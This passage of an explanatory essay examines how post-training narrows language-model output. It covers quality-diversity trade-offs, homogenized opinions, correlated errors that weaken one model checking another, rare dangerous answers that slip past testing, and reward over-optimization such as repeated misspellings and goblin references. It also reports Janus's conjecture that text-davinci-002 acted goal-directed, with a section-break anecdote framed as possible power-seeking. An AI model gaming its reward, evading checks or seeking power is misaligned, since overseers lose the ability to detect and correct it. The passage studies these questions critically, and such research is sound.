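Training has made the available combinations of quality and diversity worse. The original model at a temperature of 0.7 matches the quality of the trained model at 1 and is more diverse, and it is also more diverse at a quality of 60. Training seems to exchange diversity for quality when both models are compared at a temperature of 1. If the trained model instead reached a quality of 90, which the original couldn't reach at any setting, training would have extended the frontier and the lost diversity might be worth it.

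In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's stories scored lower for both quality and dissimilarity than those of the Tulu 3 SFT model, which was made from the same base. So Meta's chat model was well inside the quality-diversity frontier for stories, at least at the settings tested. DPO then made Tulu's stories much better but halved their dissimilarity. The SFT and DPO scores alone don't show whether a lower temperature would have given the SFT model the same quality as the DPO model with more variety.

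Whether diversity and quality trade off can depend on how they are measured. Jain and colleagues compared ways of sampling from GPT-4o and found a large trade-off between variety of wording and a reward model's scores. The trade-off became negligible when they used their own definition of diversity and had AI judges grade quality with a checklist for each prompt. They conclude that it may come from poor measures of both diversity and quality. But they changed both measures at once, and a five-point checklist can miss small losses of quality. They also compared sampling methods, not training methods, so a developer could still face a trade-off during post-training.

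### The same view and the same mistake

A widely used assistant could give one view to millions of people. Suppose a million people ask a question on which raters split 60–40. If the assistant's answers matched the raters' split, 400,000 people would receive the minority's answer. Only about 17,000 would receive it at the RLHF optimum with β at 0.1 and a reference model that gives both answers equally often.

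Researchers have found that models favor some opinions over others, that different developers' models often give similar answers, and that people's writing becomes somewhat more alike with AI help. These effects could narrow public opinion, but that is still conjecture because the writing experiments didn't track what people believed over time.

An assistant that presents both sides to everyone would be less of a concern, but bias can be harder to see than a "yes" or "no" answer. Dierking and colleagues point out that a default view can appear in framing, including which views a model mentions and how it responds to ambiguous questions. A test like the one by Lake and colleagues would still count a reply as "both" if it gave three strong arguments for one side and a weak one for the other.

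Shared mistakes are a problem when one model checks another's work. If a model is wrong 10% of the time and the checker catches nine in ten of its mistakes, 1% of the answers are undetected errors. If the checker shares half of the model's mistakes and so catches only the other half, that figure rises to 5%. Researchers can measure this overlap by counting how often two models give the same wrong answer. Jain and colleagues cite work on such correlated errors by Kim and colleagues.

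It is less clear that alignment training causes the overlap. A direct test would compare the overlap between two base models with the overlap between their aligned versions. Similar metaphors are also weak evidence of shared errors, because two models that both compare time to a river may make different mistakes in arithmetic.

### Rare behavior and lost steerability

Testers can miss behavior that a model shows only rarely. Suppose a base model gives a dangerous answer in 1% of conversations and post-training reduces this to one in 100,000. A test of 100 conversations would have a 63% chance of finding the behavior before post-training and a 0.1% chance afterward. Over a million conversations, the trained model would give far fewer dangerous answers than the base model, but it would still give about ten, so a test that finds none doesn't show that the behavior is gone.

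The rate can also change with the prompt. Answers that a model almost never gives in a chat can become common when a user asks for a list or leaves out the chat template. Researchers have measured this mainly with harmless content such as jokes, stories and US states. It is reasonable to worry that dangerous behavior returns in the same way, but those experiments don't establish that it does. Zhang and colleagues found that Verbalized Sampling barely changed how often models refused harmful requests, which suggests that some safety training still works under a prompt that restores variety.

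Loss of steerability would be a more direct safety problem, because developers also control models through written instructions. Dierking and colleagues note that if steering worked perfectly, making a model follow its developer's specification would only require identifying which rule applies. Their experiments show that one-sided training can severely weaken a model's ability to follow instructions toward the other side. But they trained models on single values, so a serious loss in current assistants is possible but unproven. Steerability also creates a risk, since a model that can adopt any perspective on request is easier to direct toward a harmful one.

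### A warning of over-optimization

When a model exploits a flaw in its reward, repetition can make the flaw visible. OpenAI's over-optimized summarizer repeated the same misspellings, and the company traced ChatGPT's repeated references to goblins to a reward that favored them. The clearest measurements come from image generation. When Chen and colleagues tuned the image model FLUX with Flow-GRPO, the reward score rose, but the images became less varied and matched their prompts less well.

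Low diversity is still an unreliable warning sign by itself. Diversity also falls when training removes nonsense or teaches a model to solve math problems, and a model could exploit a flawed reward in many ways without repeating itself. Developers learn more by also checking quality with a measure they didn't use in training. If the reward rises while diversity and that independent measure both fall, over-optimization is a likely explanation. Nobody has established how often this combined check would raise a false alarm or miss a real problem.

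### Janus's comparison with an agent

In *Mysteries of mode collapse*, Janus made the most speculative claim, that text-davinci-002's behavior on some prompts resembled that of a goal-directed agent more than that of a simulator. A base model continues the same opening in many incompatible ways, while text-davinci-002 often reached the same ending even after Janus changed words partway through. Janus added, "I do not yet know the significance of this observation."

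If the resemblance were real, it would matter for safety, because a system that pursues an outcome may find ways around obstacles. Janus saw a possible example in the wedding-party model, which ended one story with a section break. The earlier text then no longer constrained what came next, and Janus suggested this might be a simple form of power-seeking. But this is a single secondhand anecdote, and as far as Christiano knew, OpenAI didn't investigate it further.

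Returning to the same ending isn't enough to show that a model has a goal, since a marble in a bowl also returns to the bottom after a push. Christiano offered a simpler explanation for text-davinci-002, that fine-tuning mostly teaches a model to stick with the answer it would give at a temperature of 0. He acknowledged that training does something slightly more sophisticated. The changed ranking of random numbers also shows that his explanation is incomplete, but that isn't evidence that the model has a goal.

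Janus also thought the repeated endings hinted that OpenAI had trained the model on the outcomes of whole texts. The correction about the model's training weakened that inference, although raters had chosen some of the training examples by judging complete answers. According to *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, the results also did not reproduce in text-davinci-003, which did go through RLHF. If reinforcement learning had created an agent and mode collapse were a sign of it, text-davinci-003 should have shown mode collapse more clearly.

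Researchers could test for goals by blocking a model's usual route to an ending and checking whether it finds other routes to that ending more often than a model that has only learned common phrases. Until someone does this, the comparison with an agent remains a conjecture.

### The value of predictable behavior

Narrow output also has safety benefits. If a model makes the same mistake every time it gets a prompt, one test of that prompt will find it. If it makes the mistake in 1% of answers, a tester needs about 300 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it. A hospital or bank may want to give everyone the same correct answer, and varied wording makes it harder to check that it has.

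But predictable answers are not necessarily good. Suppose two assistants are each wrong in 5% of conversations. One makes scattered mistakes, while the other gives everyone the same wrong answer to 5% of questions. The second is easier to test and correct, but users can't discover its mistakes by asking again, because they get the same answer.

Developers don't have to make every kind of output equally predictable, since a model can refuse the same dangerous requests every time and still tell different jokes. Jain and colleagues partly achieved this with prompts that drew out varied creative work while keeping answers to factual questions consistent. In early training experiments, they also added their definitions of useful variety to Darling, the method that rewards both quality and diversity. The resulting models gave more meaningfully different answers than those trained with the original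 method. The change also let the researchers discourage variety on requests that need a single answer.
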